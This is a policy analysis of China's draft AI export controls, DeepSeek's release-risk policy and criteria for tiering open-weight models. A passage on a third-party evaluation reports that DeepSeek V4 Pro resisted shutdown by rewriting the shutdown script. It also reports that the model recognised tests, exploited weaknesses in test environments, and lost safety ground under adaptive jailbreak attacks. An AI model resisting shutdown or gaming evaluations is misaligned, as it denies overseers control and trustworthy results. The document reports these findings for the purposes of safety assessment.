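On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Announcement No. 48 (2026) lists 23 of them under AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The largest models would need an export permit, although the commerce ministry promises that developers who publish their weights would get one almost automatically. The announcement also started a temporary registration system the same day, so companies had to comply with part of the scheme while the catalogue was still a draft.

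Companies may not export a prohibited technology and need a permit to export a restricted one. The Foreign Trade Law already authorises the commerce ministry to adjust the catalogue together with other departments. Ministries cannot create permits on their own, but this existing authority means that export permits do not have to wait for a national AI law. A separate regime under the Export Control Law covers goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses, as Han Kun's April 2026 guide for AI companies explains. In principle, a model missing from the catalogue could still fall under that regime.

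### From the July meetings to the October draft

Reuters reported on 7 July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that the talks began in June and covered both open and closed models. Nothing had been decided at that point, and the only tiered scheme in circulation was an unofficial proposal from a legal roundtable, presumably Chen Bing's. In late July, Yuyuan Tantian argued for graded treatment to a general audience.

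OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a Financial Times report of 21 July that officials had discussed limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting them use the models as a service. The officials also wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups.

The second worry arose from the case of Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, which moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's investment-review office ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The magazine South Reviews says the case pushed the government towards systematic controls on AI exports.

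The October draft restricts open release much less than the option in the Financial Times report, possibly in part because of company pressure. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that officials had begun work on the draft in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told Yuyuan Tantian that the AI entries had changed since an early version and that the published text reflected many of the companies' requests. Companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

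### Which models the draft covers

The announcement leaves the thresholds to an annex. By South Reviews' account of it, the core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the ten best in the world.

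Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same parameter figure. Social media posts gave the compute threshold as "10e26", which in calculator and programming notation means 10 × 10^26, or 10^27, ten times the figure in South Reviews.

A model needs to meet only one condition to be restricted, so one with fewer than 2 trillion parameters can still qualify. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but South Reviews counts it among the top ten. The magazine puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above the parameter threshold. The Scholars' Draft, by comparison, refers only to "a certain level" of compute, parameters and use, and seems to require all three.

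The ranking condition is the hardest to apply before release. A developer knows its model's parameter count and training compute, but may not know its rank. South Reviews does not name a leaderboard, and many leaderboards rank only models that people can already use. The developer could run the same benchmarks privately, but its model might still enter or leave the top ten because of a competitor's release that week.

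The draft also classifies models by their training data, using the grades in the Data Security Law. It would prohibit the export of models trained on core data and restrict the export of those trained on important data. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that a model's size is irrelevant to this classification. The draft could therefore bar the export of a small model trained on sensitive power grid records, while requiring only a permit for a model a thousand times larger trained on public text. This makes sense if the aim is to protect the data, because models can reproduce parts of what they were trained on, but officials can learn little from the classification about what else a model can do.

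Agents have their own thresholds, and again South Reviews reports that meeting any one of the main three is enough for restriction:

| Technique | Reported threshold |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing it up and 90% success on the steps |
| Several agents working together | At least 60 at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with at least 85% consistency |
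| Use of tools | At least 200 outside tools, with at least 90% accuracy in choosing between them and 90% success when combining three or more |

A separate set of conditions applies to fast decision-making in changing situations. All of them must be met, including performing better than 90% of people on standard strategic games. South Reviews thinks these conditions could cover the technology behind game-playing systems from Tencent and NetEase. The controls also depend on how a system is used, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists agents for critical infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs among the proposed prohibitions.

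Two further entries concern hacking. AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code would be prohibited, and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities restricted.

### Open release and use through a hosted service

Reports that approval would be nearly automatic are largely accurate. The ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic permits and other facilitation measures", and that these would "basically achieve" *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "out as soon as it is reported". Xinhua carried the same wording. Developers would still have to apply for a permit, however, and the spokesperson did not give any grounds on which officials could refuse one.

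The controls would not cover technology that is already public, for instance through open-sourcing or academic papers. Kimi K3's weights, published in July, would therefore be unaffected, even though the model is above the parameter threshold. A successor of the same size would need an automatic permit for its first release, after which its weights would also be public and therefore exempt.

The spokesperson's general promise about open-sourcing probably does not extend to prohibited technology. Liu Hongmei told Yuyuan Tantian that companies could apply for permission to export restricted technologies but could not export prohibited ones. If so, a developer could not publish the weights of a model trained on core data, because there would be no permit to grant automatically. The final catalogue should state this exception, which the promise omits.

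For restricted models that stay closed, the main question is whether the technology itself leaves China. Someone in Brazil who sends a question to a model running in Hangzhou receives an answer and never holds the weights. The ministry does not treat that as a technology export. The spokesperson's answers give these results:

| How people abroad get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
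|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export of model technology |
| As a lightweight version on a local device | Not an export of model technology |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic permit may be available |
| Installed on other servers abroad | Export that needs an ordinary permit |
| As newly published open weights | Export with an automatic permit |
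| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The exemption for local devices fits the principle least well, because a model on a phone in Brazil has left China. The ministry may consider lightweight versions too weak to matter, but the spokesperson did not define "lightweight".

The draft has the odd effect of letting a company avoid most of the scrutiny by publishing its model's weights. If Zhipu wanted to install a restricted model on a German hospital's servers, it would need an ordinary permit, and officials could examine the buyer and the purpose. If Zhipu instead published the weights for everyone, it would get an automatic permit, and the hospital could download the model the next day. Baidu could not export the closed ERNIE 5.0 this way without giving up its exclusivity.

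This is backwards as a way to prevent misuse, because one hospital bound by a contract is a much smaller risk than an unlimited number of anonymous users. It makes more sense as industrial policy. A private sale to Meta could give one American company technology that Chinese competitors don't have. Open release gives those competitors the same weights and also spreads Chinese technology abroad, as Zhang Huibin and Xu want.

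### Registration since 16 October

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology in the annex has to register it first on a commerce ministry website. The duty includes exports that had begun but were unfinished on 16 October. It applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under the ownership or control of a foreign party, or its technology does;
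- exports in some other way for which the ministry has specifically required registration.

Publishing weights fits the second case on the list best, since an open licence lets people abroad use the technology, though the list does not mention it explicitly. On that reading, a developer above the thresholds now has to tell the government before uploading a new model. The 2023 Interim Measures do not require this of someone who only publishes weights, so the October announcement narrows a freedom that Zhu Yue and colleagues had praised a year earlier.

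The form suits an ordinary sale better than a public upload. Exporters must state the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value of the export, but the developer of an open model cannot name the recipients and may charge nothing. Exporters also have to judge for themselves whether the controls cover their technology. This should be easy when the criterion is parameter count, but harder when it is a global ranking that the company has to guess.

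Yuyuan Tantian reported that within six days DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered without difficulty and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Its commentary does not name the models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) calls the registrations an approval, but the announcement only requires companies to register, not to wait for a decision. Yuyuan Tantian also had a reason to publicise smooth cases, because its commentary was meant to calm fears of an "AI ban". The experience of two large companies with legal departments is weak evidence of how a small laboratory would fare.

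Open releases also continued elsewhere. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that Z.ai's newest model was available for download.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue. A revision in 2025 took about half a year from draft to final text. An earlier one took about a year, from late 2022 to December 2023, and the ministry dropped some entries and narrowed or clarified several new ones in response to industry comments, according to Han Kun's account. The thresholds for large models could change in the same way. They may also need regular revision afterwards, since the spokesperson promised to remove technologies that are no longer advanced.

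### The dispute over Beijing's direction

Cheung and Wang predicted in August that China would settle on three levels: free release for basic capabilities, security review for frontier ones, and domestic-only use for the most sensitive models. They acknowledged that the idea was still only under discussion among scholars and in state media. The October draft is better evidence for their prediction than they had then. It has levels, and the spokesperson said its facilitation measures reflected the idea of "graded and classified management", a term the scholars also use.

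The content of the levels matches the scholars' prediction less closely. A frontier model qualifies for an automatic permit when its developer publishes the weights, and the draft does not mention a security review. The draft places models in the top level because of their training data or sensitive use, so they may not be the most capable. This is good evidence that officials find grades a convenient way to organise controls, but much weaker evidence that they have accepted the scholars' reasons for grading open models.

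Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press four days after Cheung and Wang, thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. Webster pointed out that Xi Jinping's July speech, which many observers had taken as an endorsement of open weights, called for openness in the first of its four points but addressed risk and control in the second. Webster argued that the government could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights, by legal or other means, whenever it wanted to. Officials had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider those models unacceptable risks.

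That inference may assume too much. Officials might have allowed a release because they had examined the model and found it tolerable, or because nobody had examined it closely. But Webster's broader view has held up well. The draft makes open release easy and also sets up a procedure for controlling it, as one would expect from a government that wants to put off the choice.

After the announcement, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the outflow of models, though it was not doing so. This reading assumes the least, since it requires no guess about what officials will eventually do. If Webster is right, the government could already stop a release informally. A permit system would make that routine. To hold back one model, the ministry might only have to withdraw automatic treatment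 and process the application in the ordinary way.

In a more flattering explanation, Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft with American controls that treat countries differently, and says China governs the act of exporting by objective, measurable standards. This overstates the difference, because China would also favour some countries, although the draft does not name any to exclude. The ministry promised "more convenience and support" for certain exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in Shanghai in July.

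### Export controls and the scholars' safety tiers

Chen Bing's middle tier pairs export controls with a security assessment. The October draft applies export controls to open releases but does not require the assessment. Companies must register the parties, destination, technology and price, but safety test results are not on the announcement's list. Two models of the same size would go through the same procedure even if one refused to help with a cyber attack and the other could plan an entire one.

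The hacking entries come closer to Huang Li's negative list. The spokesperson justified them by citing the danger that non-state or malicious groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, which is a concern about misuse regardless of who owns the technology. It is unclear how far the entries apply to general-purpose models. A strong coding model can write malicious code if someone removes its safeguards. If that made it prohibited technology, China could hardly export any of its best models, and the promise of automatic permits would mean little. The entries therefore probably target specialised tools.

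The entry on vulnerability discovery covers an ability similar to one on Huang's list, but the two schemes treat it in nearly opposite ways. Under Huang's list, GLM-5.2's weights would almost certainly have stayed private. Under the draft, even if officials decided that such a model was restricted technology, its developer could still publish it with an automatic permit.

Because it is an export rule, the draft would also do nothing about misuse inside China. The registration system could still develop into a safety scheme, because it gives the government notice of a large open release while the developer can still withhold the weights. The ministry could ask for test results on the same form and reserve automatic permits for models that pass. It would then have to decide which tests to require and what counts as passing.

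## What a test before release must show

The scholars' proposals give the ministry little help in choosing those tests. Neither the Model Law nor the Scholars' Draft specifies which abilities to test or what result would stop a release, and Huang Li names two dangers but gives no way to measure them.

Official guidance has not filled the gap. In 2025 the government's non-binding AI safety framework called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system", although the Carnegie Endowment cautions that the science of measuring such risks is immature in China and elsewhere. The national standards committee TC260 published the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September. It has an appendix on grading AI risks, but it is still non-binding, so a developer can publish weights without following it. The most detailed Chinese answer so far is DeepSeek's December policy,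 which sets conditions for releasing its own models.

### Why open weights need different tests

When a company tests its chatbot, it tests the model together with the filters that screen questions and answers. Those filters stay on the company's servers when someone downloads the weights, so good results for the chatbot may not hold for the weights alone.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested the model with and without these external guardrails. In tests of whether it would resist shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The testers also tried to bypass its refusals with attacks they adapted as they went, which lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but the downloaded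 weights do not include that protection.

The shutdown figures warrant some caution because the model often recognised that benchmark as a test. It might behave better or worse when it does not suspect it is being tested.

Users can train a model further to remove its refusals or add specialist knowledge, so a test of the published file shows only the least that a determined user could get from it. To estimate the most, examiners would have to remove the refusals themselves, train the model on relevant data, connect it to suitable tools and test it again. They would need to state how much money and skill they assumed an attacker had, because the result would depend on it.

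Open weights also allow unlimited attempts. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 100 independent trials. By the statistical rule of three, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, someone who tried another 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider of a hosted model might notice the repeated requests and suspend the account, but no provider is monitoring a copy on a private machine.

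A test before open release should show that the model would give a capable user with a stated budget no material help with serious harm beyond what existing tools offer, even if that user removed the safeguards and retrained the model. The test should also leave a margin for error.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers both hosted services and open weights, but the company assesses and approves them separately. A model approved for the website and API does not automatically qualify for open release. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), DeepSeek will turn off the service's guardrails when it tests any model it intends to publish.

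The tests cover four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as persuasion and deception on a large scale;
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves.

In each domain, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They also compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of leading models that companies offer only as a service. The comparison puts it at one of three levels:

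| Level in a domain | Position | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | No release unless a red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin; the committee must also approve |

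A red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to a level of harm that DeepSeek would not accept. The safety margin is the gap between that level and the risk that remains after safeguards.

DeepSeek grades each domain separately because a model with a modest average score can still lead in one dangerous field, as *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains. Chen Bing's scheme might treat a small biological model as basic technology, but DeepSeek would give it a high level if it outperformed other models in biology.

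According to 程, the evaluators record each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the harm. The marginal contribution is close to the incremental risk that Fu and colleagues want regulators to consider. Recording the cumulative contribution would reveal a series of small increases in risk, which their approach could miss.

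DeepSeek reasonably distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so. The distinction matters for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Testing for tendencies is less useful for open-weight models, though, because a criminal can retrain a model to stop refusing harmful requests. When evaluators assess misuse, they should therefore give much more weight to what the model can do.

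The policy asks L2 developers to prefer safeguards that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data meets this aim better than a server filter, because to undo this, users would have to find the missing material and train the model on it. DeepSeek also relies on licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the four kinds of harm. These terms add little, since the company mainly uses the permissive MIT licence.

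If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). When it releases a general-purpose model, it will publish a model card, which describes the model and its limits. The card must confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under its systemic risk management policy and list the risks covered. It must also summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release decision.

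### A model at L2 in one domain

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new coding model. On a set of 100 hacking tasks, the strongest open model completes 60, the best closed model 85 and the new one 66. In the other three domains, the new model is weaker than the best open one. It is therefore at L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for everything else. (The scores are invented, and DeepSeek's experts would consider more than one number.)

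The company could put the model on its website first. Evaluators would assess it there with the filters on, and could take into account that staff can suspend accounts and fix faults.

To assess the weights, the evaluators repeat the tests in all four domains without the filters. The three L1 results need no special approval, but the cyber result triggers a red-line analysis. Suppose the evaluators set the red line at carrying out a complete attack on a defended network without human help. The model finds flaws and writes working attack code, but completes only 2 of 50 attacks. The evaluators have to judge whether that result is far enough from the red line, and how many attacks the model might complete with better tools or more training.

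DeepSeek might then train a version on less attack code, run the tests again and consider a staged release, perhaps starting with selected security companies. Z.ai has already tried this with GLM-5.3, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws the model finds, but early recipients have to keep the weights confidential.

The ethics committee makes the final decision. If it refuses, DeepSeek cannot publish the three harmless parts of the model and withhold the fourth, because a single set of weights contains all its abilities. One L2 result therefore delays the whole release. If the committee approves, DeepSeek explains why in the model card and publishes the weights.

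If the model had completed 85 hacking tasks, it would have reached L3. The committee could then approve it only if the analysis documented a safety margin, and 2 successes in 50 might not be convincing.

### The red lines behind the policy

DeepSeek takes its categories of red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. This framework is separate from the government's similarly named one and has no official force.

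The framework's first version, from 2025, sets a red line at intolerable risk and a yellow line before it as an early warning. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where developers can deploy them routinely with continued monitoring. Between the lines, developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development or deployment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this version to assess the risks of frontier models.

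To place a model in a zone, evaluators consider where people will use it, who might cause harm and which of its abilities would help them. A model that is good at virology could be acceptable in a supervised laboratory but intolerable on the open internet. This method makes open release harder to justify, because evaluators have to allow for every setting and every user. The advice for the middle zone is especially hard to follow, because a developer who chooses the first recipients of the weights can't control who has them a year later.

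DeepSeek's levels compare a model with its competitors, while the framework's zones depend on the harm it could do. A model that trails the best open one is at L1, but it could still be in the yellow zone if both are dangerous. An L3 model could be in the green zone if even the leading models were harmless in a given domain. The red-line analysis connects the levels to the zones, but DeepSeek requires it only from L2 upwards.

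Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best open and closed models in every area tested. Under the new policy, it would probably have been rated L1 in every area, with no red-line analysis. But the assessment found that V4 Pro could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities, though it could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biological tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work. Concordia warns that weaker dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once people use the model. DeepSeek could address this by requiring a short red-line analysis at L1 whenever tests without guardrails produce a worrying result.

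### Expert judgement and unpublished margins

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, for good reasons. Models quickly outgrow benchmarks, and a company that knows the pass mark can train its model to score just below it. The four domains also have no common unit, so no formula can compare two completed cyber attacks with a 40% rate of resisting shutdown, though both are worrying.

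Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether the experts have applied the same standard twice. If the committee accepts 2 complete attacks in 50 this year and 6 next year, it may have done so because it learned that the test exaggerated the danger or because it wanted to release the model.

A release rule can fall between expert judgement and a numerical limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Every policy in the original 2024 study used capability thresholds, which describe abilities that call for stronger protection. DeepSeek could describe the evidence that would normally stop a release, such as a model carrying out complete attacks on realistic networks, and require the committee to explain any exception. The experts would still have to interpret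 the tests, but they could not change the standard without saying so.

The company also does not commit to publishing its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models. Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed report could show attackers which tasks the model does best and which safeguards are easiest to remove. Chinese companies have commercial reasons for silence too. Experts told DIGITIMES that because the authorities are vigilant about AI threats, companies are discreet to avoid damaging market confidence.

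The margin justifies publishing an L3 model, and users abroad or in other companies will bear part of the risk if it is too small. They cannot check a statement that says only "We found a sufficient margin." DeepSeek could leave out the dangerous details and still publish the type of test, the number of attempts, the attacker's assumed budget and the evaluators' confidence in the result. A regulator or outside evaluator could read the full version in confidence. The model card already has to give a summary and reasons, so publishing these details would extend an existing duty.

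### Self-assessment and outside assessment

Under the policy, DeepSeek tests its own models and approves their release, which is quick and needs no new law. The teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases, and the committee can invite outside experts when it needs them. However, the committee's regular members work for DeepSeek, which can rewrite the policy at any time.

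DeepSeek's record is only partly reassuring. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a report that the company had completed an evaluation of frontier risks, but the evaluation's scope and timing were not public. Three months later, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested V3.2 for safety before releasing it. The 2026 policy and the commissioned assessment of V4 Pro clearly improve on both, though the policy has not yet stopped a release the company wanted.

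Companies sometimes accept delays for safety. 刘 mentions that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. But 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

Outside assessment would make the results more credible and might find problems that the company's staff had missed or preferred not to look for. Concordia's terms for V4 Pro are a reasonable example to follow. DeepSeek commissioned the work and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the findings. Concordia designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the report. But Concordia helped write the framework that DeepSeek now uses, so a second evaluator with different methods would be a useful check.

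An outside evaluator can also compare different companies' models on the same tests. Concordia tested V4 Pro alongside models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. DeepSeek needs this kind of comparison to assign its levels. If each company chose its own tests and reference models, two similar models could end up at different levels.

Even independent evaluators need adequate access to a model. Concordia tested V4 Pro through an API, without examining or changing its internal workings. It could therefore measure the effect of guardrails, but not how the model would behave after someone retrained the weights. The evaluators also found that V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment, which can distort scores. To test an open release properly, they would need the weights, enough computing power to retrain them, and time to read the logs.

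Requiring outside tests for every model would be wasteful. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which normally calls for independent evaluators but exempts models similar to ones already shown to be safe. A Chinese scheme could likewise let developers test most L1 models themselves and require outside tests for L2 and L3 models and for L1 models with worrying results.

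The evaluator would also need to finish testing before the upload and be able to delay the upload, at least until the committee had answered the evaluator's findings in writing.

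## What should decide a model's tier

Few regulators would have the resources to retrain and attack every model that someone uploads. A tiered scheme therefore needs a low-effort way to choose which models to test, as well as a rule for interpreting the results. The Chinese texts use five kinds of criterion: size or training compute, scale of use, strategic importance, dangerous capability, and position relative to models already available. Several texts combine them. The October export draft, for example, uses compute, parameters and a world ranking.

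| Criterion | What it measures | When officials can know it | How developers can get round it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size or training compute | Resources that went into the model | Before training, from the developer's plan | Trim the model, split it, or train it on a larger model's answers | Ordinary models outgrow the limit, while dangerous abilities need less compute |
| Scale of use | How many people and products rely on the model | Months after release | Release it under several names | More models qualify as AI use spreads |
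| Strategic importance | What the country would lose by sharing it | Roughly before training, if they know what rivals have | Describe new work as routine | Importance falls as rivals catch up |
| Dangerous capability | How much the model helps with serious harm | After training and before release | Test it with weak tools or too few attempts | The standard keeps its meaning, but tests wear out |
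| Relative position | The model's lead over others | After training, though it can change any day | Choose favourable tests or let a rival release first | The permitted level rises with each release |

### Size and training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute, in FLOP, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction. The other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameters after comparing the prediction with the real text.

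The formula counts active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active. A computer running the model still needs access to all 2.8 trillion, because the next token may go to different experts.

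Developers can make such a model much larger without much extra computation per token. A.X K2, a model in the South Korean government's AI programme, has 688 billion parameters. Its developers raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 while keeping the active parameters at 33 billion, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek R1 had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). In all three models, between 3% and 6% of the parameters are active, so the total is a poor indicator of how much computation went into training.

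The table below compares three invented models and two real ones with the limits of 2 trillion parameters and 10^26 FLOP that South Reviews reported for the export draft. The figures for Kimi K2 come from its developers' report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Reaches 2 trillion parameters? | Reaches 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
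| A (invented) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| B (invented) | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| C (invented) | 300 billion | 300 billion | 60 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not disclosed at launch | 9.7 × 10^24 if it used as many tokens as K2 | Yes | Only with about 160 trillion tokens |

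Model C took nine times as much computation to train as model B but has about an eighth as many parameters. The draft would restrict both, since a model needs to meet only one condition. If the compute limit is really 10^27, as the social media posts implied, model C would be well below it and only model B would be restricted, because of its size.

Kimi K3 is clearly above the parameter limit but almost certainly below the compute limit. To reach 10^26 FLOP, its developer, Moonshot, would have needed about ten times as many training tokens as it used for K2. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, outsiders could not do even this rough calculation on launch day, because Moonshot had not yet disclosed the active parameters or the training data. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the weights don't show how many tokens the developer used. To enforce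 a compute limit, regulators would need training records or would have to trust the developer.

Model A is far below both limits, but someone could still make it dangerous. Training it further on 100 billion tokens of specialist biology data would take about 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the original compute. Whether the resulting model could help someone make a weapon would depend on the data and the original model, and officials could not tell from its size.

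Developers can also keep a large model under the limits. A company with a model like K3 could remove enough experts to bring total parameters below 2 trillion without changing the number of active parameters, though this would probably reduce quality. It could publish two specialised models instead of one general one. Or it could train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability without counting the large model's training compute in the small model's total.

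The formula also covers only the main training run. Afterwards, developers often have a model practise on tasks and learn from the results, as Moonshot did with K2. A legal limit should specify whether this extra training counts, and whether the computation used to produce artificial training data does. Otherwise two companies could report very different totals for similar models.

Even so, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute threshold suits a permit like the Model Law's or early notice to a regulator. Compute is a better basis for deciding which models to examine than which to withhold.

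### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses compute mainly in this way. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the reported Chinese limit. Models B and C would exceed this threshold, but model A and Kimi K2 would not. Kimi K3 probably exceeds it, because it would need just over 16 trillion training tokens to do so, barely more than K2 used.

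A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act does not require a permit to publish the weights.

A provider can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, including benchmark results, parameters and the number of users. It could therefore designate a dangerous small model, provided that the model is general-purpose and someone has identified the danger.

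The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers lose the exemption if their model poses systemic risk, so a model's tier takes priority over its openness.

The Act separately exempts AI *systems*, meaning products built with models, that are released under free and open-source licences. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds this exemption very limited in scope and criticises the lack of a precise definition, which encourages companies to offer "openish" systems. Companies would gain more from stretching the open-source label under the Scholars' Draft, which offers an exemption from the whole law, than in Europe, where developers of the most powerful models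 would still face systemic-risk duties.

### How fixed limits age

As the technology improves, a fixed limit begins to cover ordinary models and stops covering some dangerous ones.

Moonshot's largest open model grew from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later. At that rate, it would reach nearly 8 trillion after another year, and many smaller models would have passed 2 trillion. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely. If the parameter limit stays the same, the share they can export freely will shrink each year.

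Meanwhile, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. Moonshot attributes part of K3's improvement to a new architecture, a sparser mixture of experts and better training data. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the company estimates these changes made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for K2, measured by improvement per unit of compute. If K3 used as many tokens as K2, its raw compute was only 3.25 times as large, but the efficiency gain made it equivalent to about eight times K2's.

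Suppose efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 2.5 every year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today would then take:

- 4 × 10^25 after one year;
- 1.6 × 10^25 after two years;
- 6.4 × 10^24 after three years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

This is only an illustration, because the factor is one company's estimate from one pair of models and measures general improvement. The compute needed to train a model in hacking or biology could fall at a different rate, and a specialised model might already need far less than a general one.

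Regulators can't correct both errors by moving the limit. If they raise it to spare ordinary models, more of the dangerous ones will fall below it. If they lower it to keep up with gains in efficiency, they will have to process many harmless releases. The ministry's promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced addresses only the burden on ordinary models, because a model that can attack a power grid is still dangerous after better models appear.

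The officials who set a limit should at least be able to change it quickly. The EU Act lets the Commission amend the Act's thresholds without rewriting the law, and the October announcement invited comments on both the technical indicators and the general policy. A yearly review seems the minimum, because Moonshot's models nearly tripled in size in a year.

### Use and strategic value

Scale of use is a good criterion for harms that grow with the number of users. Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin and colleagues (2026), in *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究*, a Chinese engineering article on the risks of language models, give it a precise weight. They score a risk from 1 to 9 on several scales and combine the scores as follows:

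- impact = 0.6 × damage + 0.4 × affected users
- likelihood = 0.4 × reproducibility + 0.4 × ease of exploitation + 0.2 × discoverability

A matrix then combines each risk's impact and likelihood into a grade of high, medium or low. Each risk gets its own grade, so one model can have several.

The article's worked example is a search-engine chatbot that answered questions about common prescription drugs. Only 54% of its 500 answers agreed with the scientific consensus, and experts judged that 22% could lead to serious harm or death. The article scores this risk 9 for damage and 9 for affected users, so its impact is 9. The likelihood is 7.2, and the overall grade is high. Popularity should count, because the same bad answer does far more harm when millions of people ask the question.

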